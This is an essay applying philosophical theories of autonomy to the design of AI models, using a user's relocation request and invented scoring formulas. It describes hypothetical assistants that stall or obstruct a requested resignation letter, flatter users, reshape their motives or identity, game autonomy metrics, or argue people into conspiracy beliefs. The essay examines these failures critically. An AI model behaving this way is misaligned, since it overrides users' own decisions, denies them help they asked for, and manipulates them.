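A person's alternatives also matter more for autonomy than for responsibility. Fischer thinks responsibility requires a kind of control that does not depend on being able to do otherwise. He compares his view with John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room for his own reasons, unaware that the door is locked. The man may well be responsible for staying. But an AI system that aims to support autonomy should probably take into account that a user could not afford to leave her flat, even if she is content there. Knutzen holds that living an autonomous life requires options, though holding a belief autonomously does not.

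Moral responsibility requires only the capacity to respond to reasons, because people can be to blame for failing to use it. Knutzen thinks that autonomy also involves exercising the capacity successfully. His example is Randy, a man in his thirties who plays video games all day, although he thinks he ought to do something more valuable and is able to. Randy's capacity gives other people a strong reason to let him live as he chooses, but he falls short of autonomy as an ideal. A system that maximized the exercise of this capacity would have a reason to get Randy to do something more valuable. Knutzen thinks that people can promote the ideal in others, but they must respect others' right to choose, and they can only help indirectly, because achieving the ideal consists in using one's own powers.

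The link with responsibility is clearest in the case of JoJo, from *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf, 1987). JoJo, the son of an evil and sadistic tyrant, grows up sharing his father's values completely. He has the desires he wants to have, so he could pass an endorsement test. Wolf argues that he is neither free nor morally responsible, because his upbringing has undermined his ability to tell right from wrong.

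In his early work, Paul Benson proposed a related condition called normative competence. A person needs to know which standards apply to her actions, appreciate them, and use them to evaluate her options. These are the standards of the people and institutions in her life, such as her family, friends, workplace and neighbourhood, whereas Wolf's are objective moral reasons. On both accounts, a competent person can still do something unreasonable or wrong.

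Critics object that these views confuse autonomy with responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that JoJo's upbringing may excuse him from full responsibility, but doubts that this shows his acts are not his own. Benson later revised his account to keep the two ideas apart. Knutzen thinks they belong together, since a person who is the author of her life must be answerable for it. For a designer, the objection is partly about describing a system's aims honestly. If a system treats JoJo's cruelty as a lack of autonomy, it will count teaching him better values as making him more autonomous. That may be worth doing, but the developer should call it moral education.

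It is also unclear whose norms should set the standard. The college student who worries about not having "the right look" is competent with the beauty norms around her. Anyone who says she lacks normative competence must judge her from another standpoint, and Benson's theory does not specify where that standpoint comes from. Benson recognized a version of this difficulty. He wrote that free agency could seem a self-destructive goal where the prevailing norms deny women's dignity, and he hoped that activities such as consciousness-raising would produce alternative norms.

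In the relocation request, the user's family may think that a woman should follow her partner's career, while her colleagues may think that nobody should resign without another job lined up. An assistant using Benson's standard would have to pick between these groups, and one using Wolf's would depend on its developer's beliefs about objective morality. Knutzen argues that the idea of objective standards is less demanding than it sounds, because it is compatible with all the main theories of what makes a life go well, including those based on what a well-informed person would want. This is a fair defence of a philosophical account, but a system that has to count correct responses needs an actual answer in each case.

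Knutzen allows that reasons don't always determine a single correct choice. He calls a person's freedom to choose among the remaining options elective control. For example, a user may have no better reason to live by the sea than near the mountains. If the assistant's objective has no category for such choices, the assistant will treat some matters of taste as mistakes.

### Informing, arguing and training

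An assistant pursuing this objective would respond to the relocation request by first checking and supplying facts. Before drafting the resignation letter, it might ask whether her partner has signed a contract, and tell her about notice periods, rents and employers in the new city. If she thought resigning was her only way to leave, it would mention a transfer or unpaid leave. It would also argue with her when she seemed to give a reason too little weight. An assistant that aimed to improve her own reasoning would appeal to things she already accepts, for example by reminding her that she recently called her job the best part of her week. If it aimed instead to help her respond to reasons that exist independently of her views, it could tell her that her career matters whether or not she thinks so.

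AI systems can change people's minds by arguing, and Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites a 2024 *Science* study by Thomas Costello and colleagues as an early sign that they can do so while supporting people's autonomy. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they saw for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, addressing each person's own evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true and none as false.

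This looks like responsiveness to reasons, and a 2025 follow-up supports that reading. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without using facts and evidence, the effect largely disappeared. But people who respond well to reasons should be harder to persuade with bad ones. In experiments that Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026, GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. So people seem to respond to what looks like evidence, and whether this brings them closer to the truth depends heavily on how accurate the system is.

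An assistant could make the user less dependent on its accuracy by training her judgement. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning classroom. The tutor made sure they completed the reasoning steps themselves. The paper contrasts this with what medical educators call never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire the skill. It recommends that designers think less about how much help to give and more about which parts of an activity to leave to the person. In the example of the move, the assistant might compile the rents and train times but leave the user to decide how much her friendships should count against her partner's salary.

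Arguing and training both take up the user's time, and an objective that rewards every improvement gives the assistant no reason to stop. She asked for a letter and a plan but could end up in a long discussion of her relationship, which she might reasonably find intrusive even if every point in it were correct.

### The user who always follows good advice

Now suppose the assistant is almost always right and the user simply does what it recommends. The table extends the ten-situation example, again with invented numbers.

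| What the assistant does | Reasons she recognizes | Reasons she acts on | Reasons she acts on once the assistant is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Trains her judgement | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Tells her what to do | 8 | 10 | 1 |

An AI system that maximized how often a user responded correctly to reasons would tell her what to do. Her actions would then track reasons perfectly, but it is less clear whether the mechanism that produced them would be her own.

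Arguably, it would. If the mechanism is following the assistant, it responds to reasons extremely well, because different reasons would produce different advice and she would act on that instead. Nobody is secretly controlling her. She can also take responsibility for her policy of following the assistant by choosing it and deciding to answer for the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an agent must treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone's advice. Patients do something similar when they choose a good doctor and take the prescribed pills.

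However, moderate reasons-responsiveness requires that the person herself would recognize a range of reasons, and this user may only need to recognize that the assistant has recommended something. A recommendation can be a good reason if she can tell when to trust it. It therefore matters what she would do if the assistant made a mistake, such as planning the move for the week of her sister's operation or basing her budget on the wrong salary. If she would notice and overrule it, her own judgement is still part of the mechanism. If she would go ahead regardless, it is hard to call the mechanism her own, because she responds to reasons only as long as the assistant does.

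The user in the relocation request already defers to her partner. If he were as accurate as the assistant, deferring to him would track reasons as well as deferring to the assistant would. A system with this objective could therefore succeed by getting her to defer to it instead.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat thinking for oneself as a matter of degree, which may be more appropriate here than a yes-or-no verdict. Its typical features include working things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own competence, and believing conscientiously. They argue that a nine-year-old who uses the writing assistant Grammarly has very little of this autonomy, while a professional editor who uses it keeps a great deal because she can judge its suggestions. By this standard, the user who always follows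 good advice does poorly on working things out but may do well on trust. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent but still believe in their own competence. A developer should therefore not rely on asking users whether they could manage alone.

*Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines autonomy within particular areas of skill, such as medicine or finance. It defines this autonomy as the skill to make informed judgements in the area, together with the capacity to form genuine values and preferences of one's own there. The paper argues that AI support can weaken the skill when it gives no reliable sign of having failed, and can shift people's values without their noticing. For example, an assistant that always discussed salary first might gradually lead a user to treat salary as what matters most in a job. Her choices would then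 look correct when judged by the values she had picked up from the assistant.

To prevent this, Buijsman and colleagues propose that designers specify the AI's role carefully, support users in reflecting on their own practice, and build in "defeater mechanisms". In epistemology, a defeater is information that undermines a reason for believing something. In the relocation plan, the assistant could say which of its figures are out of date, or that it doesn't know how her partner would react if she asked to stay. This would help the user decide whether to trust its advice.

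### Koralus's Socratic alternative

Koralus wants the assistant to ask questions instead of steering the user towards an answer. He accepts that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle alone, but he fears that systems that frame and recommend their choices will give them "autocomplete for life". His alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject and does not try to win them over to a particular view.

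The argument rests on the claim that a question can change someone's mind by her own standards, whoever asks it. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether you would know it was noon if you looked at noon at a watch that read twelve only because, unknown to you, it had stopped. Most people say no and give up their definition, and Koralus holds that the change is their own even though the question came from someone else. He says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning, if it would survive an appropriate range of such questions. People need not seek out every possible question, which would paralyse them, but they should respond to the ones that come up.

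This account is closer to Mele's than to Wolf's, because the person's own reasoning determines what counts as a good answer. It also has a plausible implication for the user who always follows advice. She can be in equilibrium if her reliance on the assistant would survive questions about when the assistant goes wrong and what it leaves out, provided she would change her mind if her reliance did not survive them.

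The form of a question does not guarantee any of this. Koralus imagines a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables, and would choose the same after reflection. A banner asking whether he has seen what is most popular today plays on his fear of missing out, and he orders something else. Koralus therefore thinks the system itself must be seeking the truth.

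Koralus also argues against relying on an adviser even if it is accurate now. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could sensibly accept whatever pension their employer provided. When pension arrangements changed, this no longer worked well for them, and they had little practice in planning for themselves. A user who relies on an assistant's model of the world may likewise be unprepared when that model becomes outdated. Koralus adds that people partly discover their values by making decisions, so a user who leaves decisions to the assistant may also know less about what she wants.

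Someone still has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus leaves this to communities of people trying to find the truth, and lets users choose which communities to join. But the user in the relocation request might choose one in which nobody asks why her job should count for less than her partner's, which is Benson's problem again. If the developer adds the question, the developer helps set the standard. Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's opinions influence which questions come up. His safeguard is that the student may answer them differently, and he does not regard continuing disagreement as a failure.

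Koralus outlines a design but does not test it. A developer could test this safeguard by recording, before each conversation, what the assistant would recommend, and later comparing that with what the user decided. If users almost always agreed with the assistant, even on questions where informed people differ, its questions would probably be working as advice.

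## Defining autonomy by required values or self-respect

On the accounts so far, a user who reasons well and endorses her motives can be autonomous even if she believes that her own interests hardly matter. If everyone around her agrees, even a long series of good questions might not change that belief. Some philosophers conclude that a definition of autonomy should restrict what a person can value, or at least require her to have a certain attitude toward herself. A developer who followed them would have to decide what an assistant should require of its users.

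### Stoljar's "feminist intuition"

Natalie Stoljar argues for such restrictions using Kristin Luker's book *Taking Chances*, a study of women who had access to contraception and knew how to use it, but took risks, became pregnant and had abortions. Luker argued that the women were not irrational, because they had weighed the drawbacks of contraception against its benefits. *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee 2022) lists some of the norms behind their decisions, including that it was unseemly for a woman to plan for sex and that only a woman who could bear children was worth marrying. Stoljar holds that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous, and calls this the "feminist intuition".

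These women could pass the usual procedural tests, since they may have endorsed their motives and reasoned coherently. The college student in Benson's example, who has come to believe that her worth depends on her looks, could pass them too. Stoljar argues that the women lacked normative competence, which on this version requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. A woman who has absorbed the norm that motherhood makes her worthier has a false belief and can no longer see that it is false.

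Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar reads too much into the interviews. A woman who wanted to marry in the 1960s might have risked pregnancy because she knew men wanted proof of fertility, without caring about such proof herself. Another woman had stopped using contraception because the responsibility spoiled her enjoyment of sex, which Sperry considers closer to a protest against oppressive norms than a surrender to them. An assistant would often face the same ambiguity. A user who says that only her partner's wishes matter may believe it, or she may have learned that arguing with him isn't worth the trouble.

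Oppressive norms can also influence choices that look harmless. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, cites an international study in which boys and girls who were equally good at mathematics and science had markedly different aspirations. Parents are also more likely to expect sons to go into technical careers. If every preference that such norms influence lacks autonomy, a woman's decision to become a nurse might not be autonomous even when a man's identical decision is. A designer therefore cannot capture Stoljar's intuition just by listing forbidden choices.

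### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster's standard example of an adaptive preference is a fox who can't reach some grapes and stops wanting them. The change happens unconsciously and spares him the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. This distinguishes it from learning, as when a fox tastes a grape and finds it sour.

Other writers use the term for preferences that come from lifelong habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Martha Nussbaum's discussion of poor working women in India who stayed with abusive husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women simply had to put up with it.

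Elster's fox and Vasanti would need different help. An assistant can test for sour grapes by making the option available again. If the user in the relocation request learns that she could keep her job and work remotely, and then remembers how much she likes it, she had probably adjusted to a loss she thought was unavoidable. The same test might reveal nothing about Vasanti, who never stopped disliking the abuse but adapted her beliefs about what she is entitled to.

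Serene Khader argues that adaptive preferences are compatible with both autonomy and agency, although many philosophers treat them as a clear case of missing autonomy. Khader's account is weakly perfectionist, meaning that it relies on a modest view of what is good for people. On this account, Vasanti's resignation can be bad for her and still be her own. If Khader is right, a developer who wants an assistant to help someone like Vasanti should give it a separate aim concerned with her welfare. Treating her resignation as a lack of autonomy would misdescribe the problem and might lead the assistant to discount what she says.

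### Hill on equal rights and Babbitt on objective interests

Hill's argument about servility fits Vasanti better than Elster's does. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) explains that a servile person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being. She may not know she has them, or she may value them too little. The Deferential Wife seems to value them too little, since she agrees that women are the equals of men. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, reports Hill's conclusion that failing to appreciate these rights violates a duty to oneself. The encyclopedia presents the argument as a strong substantive account of autonomy, on which choosing subservience is not autonomous because it involves a moral mistake about one's own standing.

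Susan Babbitt appeals to interests instead of rights. She argues that choosing a life of autonomy is in the Deferential Wife's objective interest, but doubts that better reasoning would lead the wife to choose it. Even if the wife had all the relevant information, reasoned perfectly about how to achieve her ends, and could vividly imagine the results of every choice, she would still defer, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. She would need a conversion in her sense of who she is before she could choose what is good for her.

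This plausibly explains why giving people information often fails to change them, but it is alarming as an objective for an AI system. An assistant that supplied facts and arguments would keep failing to meet the objective, so a strong optimizer would look for ways to change the user's identity. The user's protests would give it no reason to stop, because they would come from the self it was trying to replace.

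### Self-trust and self-worth

Weak substantive accounts require an autonomous person to have a certain attitude towards themselves, but do not restrict what they choose. For Trudy Govier, this attitude is self-trust. People who reflect on their lives have to rely on their own judgement, and they can do this when criticised only if they have some sense of their own competence and worth. Govier's evidence comes from victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves and to think less of their own judgement afterwards. But *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (Govier, 1993) allows that a person can have too much self-trust.

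Carolyn McLeod defines self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity, and shows how other people's reactions can weaken it. In one of her examples, a woman named Anna is in emotional turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks. People tend not to see such a loss as something to grieve over, and say things like "it was a blessing in disguise". Because nobody takes her feelings seriously, Anna comes to feel incompetent even to describe them. An assistant could easily do something similar. If the user in the relocation request says she will miss her colleagues and the assistant replies that she will soon make new friends, it is telling her, though kindly, that she is wrong to mind.

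In a 1994 paper, Benson describes a woman who is excitable, imaginative and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, regards her as mentally unstable, and his view fits the medical science of the time. She loses confidence in her ability to make decisions and begins to avoid other people. She can still reason, and she has what look like good grounds for distrusting herself, so she does not resist these changes. Benson nevertheless thinks she lacks autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

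Allen (2008), in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, tries to explain the case without requiring any particular attitude. The wife would reject the way she reached her decisions if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. But a decision based on a false belief can still be free, as when someone takes an umbrella because of a wrong weather forecast. Allen argues that the diagnosis, unlike the forecast, damaged the wife's ability to evaluate her own abilities, character and conduct. Benson replied that she still had her deliberative skills and had only stopped trusting herself to use them. On either view, an assistant should tell her that the diagnosis is wrong and help her start making decisions again.

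It is unclear whether the college student fails Benson's requirement. She accepts the fashion industry's standards and might feel quite competent to answer for her conduct by them. Someone who has fully embraced an oppressive norm may defend it with great confidence. The weak view therefore explains the case of the physician's wife, who has lost her confidence, much better than that of a woman who is proud to serve.

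### Two objectives

Two invented scores illustrate how the strong and weak views would guide an assistant. Both build on the earlier endorsement score *E*, in which *w* is the importance of each thing a person does and *e* indicates whether she endorses her motive for it.

The strong score adds a factor *p*, which is 0 if the choice has a forbidden content and 1 otherwise:

*S* = (sum of *w* × *e* × *p*) ÷ (sum of *w*)

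The weak score ignores the content of her choices but requires a minimum level of self-respect, *m*. If *r* is her measured self-respect, then:

*W* = *E* if *r* is at least *m*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that over a month the user again works on a project at her job (importance 4), runs (1), turns down her friends because her partner dislikes them (3), and approves whatever he wants to spend (2). This time she endorses all four motives. The strong objective forbids doing something only because one's partner wants it. The weak objective requires self-respect of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hers measures 0.4.

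| What the assistant does | Endorsement score | Strong score | Weak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Talks her into seeing her friends | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Suggests that she turn them down because she is tired | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Shows her evidence of her good judgement, raising *r* to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Flatters her, raising *r* to 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

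An assistant with the strong objective has a reason to steer her away from servile choices. Faced with the relocation request, it might put off writing the resignation letter, dwell on her career prospects and keep suggesting ways to stay. It could also let her move but change her motive. If it persuaded her that she had always wanted to live by the sea, the same letter would no longer count as servile. The developer could prevent this by forbidding the move whatever her motive, but the assistant would then obstruct anyone who moved for a partner's job, including people whose partners had once moved for theirs.

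An assistant with the weak objective would have no reason to change what she chooses. It would write the letter and also try to build her confidence. It might ask which neighbourhood she prefers before listing its own suggestions, and remind her that she planned their last move well. If she disagreed with its budget, it would treat her objection as information about the budget.

Oddly, the weak score drops to zero for everything she does, including the project at work, when her self-respect is low. Until she reaches the minimum, helping her with things she already wants to do doesn't raise the score. A developer could reduce this problem by measuring self-respect in each area of her life, since she may trust herself completely at work and hardly at all at home.

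### Flattery and justified self-trust

Flattery and honest encouragement get the same weak score in the table. Flattery is usually easier, because the assistant can tell any user that she has wonderful judgement without finding out whether it is true.

Allen explains why this could reduce the user's autonomy. A person taken in by flattery at first loses only the wish to reconsider her picture of herself. If she comes to depend on the praise, her ability to evaluate herself can atrophy, and she ends up like the victim of a false diagnosis. Allen imagines a supervisor who regularly tells an insecure employee that nobody else in the department can do a menial job properly, so that the employee keeps doing it. An assistant could use the same method by telling the user that few people are so generous to their partners. Her self-respect score would rise, and she would be even less likely to refuse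 her partner.

Tanesini distinguishes a healthy confidence in one's own intellect from arrogant, timid and servile forms of self-trust, all of which focus a person on her own vulnerability instead of on finding things out. A questionnaire that measures only how much a person trusts herself cannot detect these differences, and may well give an arrogant person the highest score.

McLeod argues that self-trust supports autonomy only when it is justified. In a review of McLeod's book *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, Perry explains that both too much and too little self-trust harm autonomy. A developer could apply this by comparing a user's confidence with her performance. Suppose the assistant tells her that she has a gift for reading leases. The developer then gives her three sample leases, each with an expensive clause in the small print, and she misses all three clauses. Her new confidence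 should not count towards the weak score. The assistant would have to teach her what to look for and praise her when she found it.

A user's confidence can also be accurate by luck, since an assistant that praises everyone will sometimes be right. The developer should therefore check whether her confidence would fall if she began to make mistakes. If it would not, it probably depends more on the praise than on her record.

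A user's self-distrust can be unjustified even when it is accurate. Perry describes McLeod's example of a woman who does not trust herself to make complicated medical decisions because people have always told her that uneducated women can't. Her distrust may fit her present abilities, but it is unjustified because what they told her is false. McLeod advises health professionals to correct the false belief and guide the patient through the decision in a way that builds her self-trust. They should also take care in how they deliver bad news, if Allen is right that constantly reminding someone of her real faults, as though nothing could be done about them, can damage her as much as flattery can.

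This solution works for leases and budgets, where someone can check the answers, but not for deciding whether the user's friendships should count for more than her partner's salary. To grade her competence on that question, the assistant would need a view about the right answer, which would turn the weak objective into a strong one.

Moral self-respect needs no such test. Lee reports that Diana Meyers distinguishes it from psychological self-respect, which people can inflate, whereas nobody can have too much moral self-respect. An assistant that tells a user that her interests matter as much as her partner's is telling her what Hill says is true of everyone, whatever their talents, rather than flattering her.

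### Is it still self-government?

The main philosophical objection to strong accounts is that people can govern themselves without governing themselves rightly. Garnett presents this as a dilemma. If autonomy is government by a person's own self, a theorist can't rule out any value in advance, because human psychology is flexible enough for deference to be part of someone's deepest self. If autonomy is something else, the theorist has to explain why having bad values is a failure of self-government rather than some other kind of failure.

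Sonya Charles tries to answer this objection by counting only false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. Garnett replies that a belief which will reduce someone's self-determination later does not obviously reduce it now. That seems right, and it leaves strong accounts without a convincing link between holding forbidden values and lacking autonomy.

Weak accounts have a better answer. The physician's wife no longer presents herself as someone who can decide, and it is hard to see how a person governs her life without doing that. But Knutzen points out that accounts like Benson's later one require self-respect without requiring any ability to recognize good reasons. Meyers's "macho male", for example, expects to dominate his wife, sometimes beats her, and respects himself for it, so an assistant that measured only his self-respect would find nothing to improve.

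Under Stoljar's theory, by contrast, he lacks autonomy because he has also absorbed a false norm. Lee finds this implausible too, since it gives him the same status as the women who suffer from such norms, although his social position gives him advantages they lack.

Even people who accept that some values undermine autonomy rarely agree on which ones. Friedman answers Stoljar with an opposing feminist intuition that the lives of traditionally subordinate women often express values worth caring about and need not be slavish. Allen holds that even a life of servitude is free if the person, on reflection, accepts it as a calling. A developer could avoid most of this disagreement by forbidding only extreme choices, such as selling oneself into slavery. But users rarely ask an assistant for help with such choices, and the objective would not guide its response to requests like the one about the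 move.

Walsh thinks a procedural account can deal with oppression if it follows a choice over time. A person can autonomously choose to defer, or even to submit, if she is competent and the choice connects with her own values when she makes it or as she continues with it. An assistant built on this view could write the letter now and ask again six months after the move, without assuming either answer is wrong.

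### Disrespect and the Pirzadi women

Many defenders of content-neutral accounts say that substantive ones are disrespectful. John Christman imagines a woman who has accepted a subservient position out of sincere religious devotion and whose reasoning has no defects. He says that denying her autonomy is "tantamount to silencing" her voice.

Daventry replies that people call others immoral or unfree, and no one thinks the theories behind those judgements are disrespectful. It may be disrespectful to deny that someone is autonomous when she is, but this can't show that a theory is wrong unless we already know who is autonomous. Daventry also separates having the authority to govern oneself from succeeding in doing so. Having the capacity to govern oneself may be enough to have the authority, so a theorist can say that a woman's choice is not fully autonomous and still oppose any paternalistic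 interference with it.

This defends a theory well, but if an assistant's objective is to promote autonomy, any shortfall gives it a reason to intervene. That objective also puts the burden of change on the user. Meyers similarly complains that substantive theories leave too much of the fight against injustice to vulnerable people. Daventry answers that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as much of a duty to end it. But the assistant talks to the user, and may have no way to make her partner do his share.

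Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi women in India shows how a strong objective could go wrong. These women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public, and they know that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty that veiling expresses and the higher standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Because they are aware of the disadvantages, they do not resemble Elster's fox, and Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

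A strong objective that forbade seclusion would score a Pirzadi woman's decision to remain secluded as zero, however carefully she had considered it. Under a weak objective, she might score very well, because her position in the community may give her self-respect. If she asked for help finding a tutor to teach her at home, an assistant with the weak objective would help her choose one, while an assistant with the strong objective might keep asking why she doesn't go to college.

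Narayan's own account requires much less than either objective. She counts a choice as autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not literally being coerced. Sarah Buss also treats autonomy as the default. In her view, a person loses it only when an affliction such as intense pain, fear, fatigue or depression is severe enough to distort their reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, such minimal accounts are useful for limiting state interference but overlook the subtler effects of oppression, which seldom produce an impairment or direct coercion.

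Minimal accounts would work better as a limit on an assistant's conduct than as a goal. An assistant that used Buss's account might suggest that an exhausted user sleep on her decision, but most healthy users would already count as autonomous, so it would have no autonomy to increase. Narayan also allows for a "thick" conception of autonomy alongside the "thin" one, with different roles for each. Similarly, a developer could use the thin conception to decide when the assistant may obstruct or delay a request, and a weak substantive account to decide how it treats the user while helping her. As long as the user in the relocation request was well and nobody was forcing her, the assistant would then give her the letter and the plan, and would ask for her opinion and take it seriously. But Narayan's test covers only outright coercion, so it would miss a partner who never threatened her but controlled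 all her money.

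## Defining autonomy by relationships and social position

If a user's partner controls the household's money, she might get out of practice at making decisions, or come to think that he should be the one to explain the couple's choices. Or he might have the power to stop her from acting on her decisions, even if he never uses it. Relational theorists disagree about which of these is a loss of autonomy. Depending on which view it was built on, an assistant might, for example, introduce her to new people or help get her name on a lease.

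### Relationships that build skills

Causal theorists are mainly concerned about the lost practice. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in 1989 that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, rather than isolation, enable people to be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a causal claim. Nedelsky may have meant something stronger, since Walsh quotes her call for a conception of autonomy that includes "the constitutiveness of social relations".

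Diana Meyers argues that relationships can develop or damage the skills that make a person autonomous. An autonomous person can discover what she feels and wants, define the kind of person she means to be, and direct her life accordingly. Meyers thinks that the usual upbringing of Western women, which encourages them to be emotionally receptive, probably helps with self-discovery but hinders self-definition and self-direction. The pattern tends to be reversed for men.

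People can also learn these skills as adults. Meyers discusses education programmes for women in communities that practise female genital cutting. One asked women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Meyers praises the programmes for exercising the women's introspection and imagination, and does not assume that a woman who later complies with the custom has failed to choose for herself.

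An assistant with this objective might ask the user to imagine an ordinary weekday in the new city, first with a job and then without one. It might also put her in touch with people who have moved for a partner's work. But under this objective, these people matter only for their effect on her skills. If talking to the assistant built the same skills faster, the assistant would have no reason to prefer that she talk to a friend.

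### Answering for oneself

In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), Andrea Westlund defines autonomy as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to outside critics for the commitments that guide one's actions. An autonomous person treats other people as entitled to ask for her reasons, but she need not live among equals or value equality.

Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to listen and respond to critics, even if they never convince her, and on Westlund's account only she is autonomous.

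Westlund (2011) explains in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that a deeply deferential person may be able to examine objections and construct arguments, but doesn't expect herself to do so. When someone challenges her commitments, she hears the challenge as addressed through her to the person she defers to.

An assistant could check for this in the relocation request by asking the user why her job should count for less than her partner's. The reply "You'd have to ask him" would suggest deep deference. If she said "Because he supported us while I retrained, and I never liked this job much," she would be giving her own answer, whether or not it is a good one.

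The assistant would not have to challenge every belief the user holds. Westlund thinks most people have some deeply held values that nobody has ever questioned, and that they can still hold those values autonomously if they would answer for them. She also thinks answerability takes some humility, so too much confidence can undermine it. On this view, an assistant that kept telling the user her decisions were sound could make her less autonomous.

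An assistant could easily game the objective by supplying the user's answers. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, warns that a purely dialogical account may favour articulate people and hide oppressive influences. A language model makes this worse because it can write a user an eloquent defence of almost anything. If the developer graded the replies of a user who repeats her partner's reasons, the assistant could raise her score by rehearsing the replies with her, and she would then recite the assistant's reasons instead.

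Lee nevertheless recommends dialogue as a way of deciding whom to call autonomous. Her example is Jane, a contented housewife who would strongly object to being told that she had merely internalized oppression. Judging Jane without asking for her reasons is disrespectful and may well get her psychology wrong. An assistant that has inferred from a user's old messages that she lacks autonomy should likewise ask for her reasons and be ready to change its mind.

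In her later *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund gives other people a larger role, arguing that a person's authority over her own choices depends partly on others recognizing it. If a user says that she doesn't want to discuss her relationship and the assistant treats this as negotiable, it directly weakens her authority, even if its next question is helpful.

### Power over one's own life

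Marina Oshana holds that a person could have excellent skills and answer every critic but still lack autonomy if someone else decides how she lives. Baumann (2008) sets out Oshana's conditions in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*. The psychological conditions include being able to reflect critically and regarding oneself as worthy of directing one's own life. The person must also be able to defend her control over the key parts of her life against people or institutions that might try to coerce her, and she must have an adequate range of options, a condition Joseph Raz also defended.

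Lastly, she must be substantively independent. She needs sufficient material and psychological resources. She must be able to pursue goals that differ from those of the people with authority over her, without risking reprisals serious enough to deter her. Others must not require her to take responsibility for their needs and failings, unless her role makes that reasonable.

Oshana defends these conditions with cases of people who accept a lack of control. Her contented slave knowingly and freely chose slavery. He is not autonomous, because his master can do what he likes with him, even if the master never punishes him. Oshana's Taliban Woman endorses her way of life, but she can follow her plans only because other people allow it. She is not allowed to earn her own living, travel without a male relative's permission or keep legal custody of her children, and any show of independence would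 bring swift and harsh punishment.

In the reverse case, a freed prisoner has the necessary psychological abilities and now lives in conditions that allow him to run his own life, but he would rather go back to prison. Oshana counts him as autonomous because, on her account, a person loses autonomy only by actually being subject to someone else's will, not by wishing to be.

Westlund and Oshana therefore disagree about the first fundamentalist woman if the people around her would punish her for changing her mind. *Islamist Women’s Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that the two philosophers reached conflicting conclusions about the Taliban woman herself. On a causal view, neither conclusion follows automatically, because her upbringing might have damaged her skills or left them intact.

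Oshana relies heavily on the intuition that the slave and the Taliban woman are not autonomous, which many philosophers don't share. Baumann suggests asking first what the concept is for, which is good advice for a designer. Westlund's test can help an assistant judge whether it is hearing the user's own view of the move, and Oshana's can help it find out what would happen to the user if she changed her mind.

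### The lowest-control score

An invented score illustrates how a system might pursue the external part of Oshana's account. For each important area of a person's life, let *c* be the extent to which she could run it her own way if someone with power over her objected. It ranges from 0, where the other person would certainly get his way, to 1, where he could do nothing to stop her. Her score is the lowest of these:

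*C* = min(*c* for income, *c* for housing, *c* for movement, *c* for relationships)

Oshana does not give this formula. It uses the lowest value because an average would let a lot of control in one area make up for having none in another. A woman who can travel wherever she likes, but whose partner could put her out of her home tomorrow, has to consider his wishes about everything else too.

In the table, the user has her own salary, but her partner has the final say over their savings and only his name is on the lease.

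| What happens | Income | Housing | Movement | Relationships | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| She becomes happier about his control, or angrier | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| She gets a pay rise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The landlord adds her name to the lease | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| She resigns and moves to a flat in her partner's name | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
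| She moves with a job of her own and a joint lease | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She leaves her partner and rents alone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

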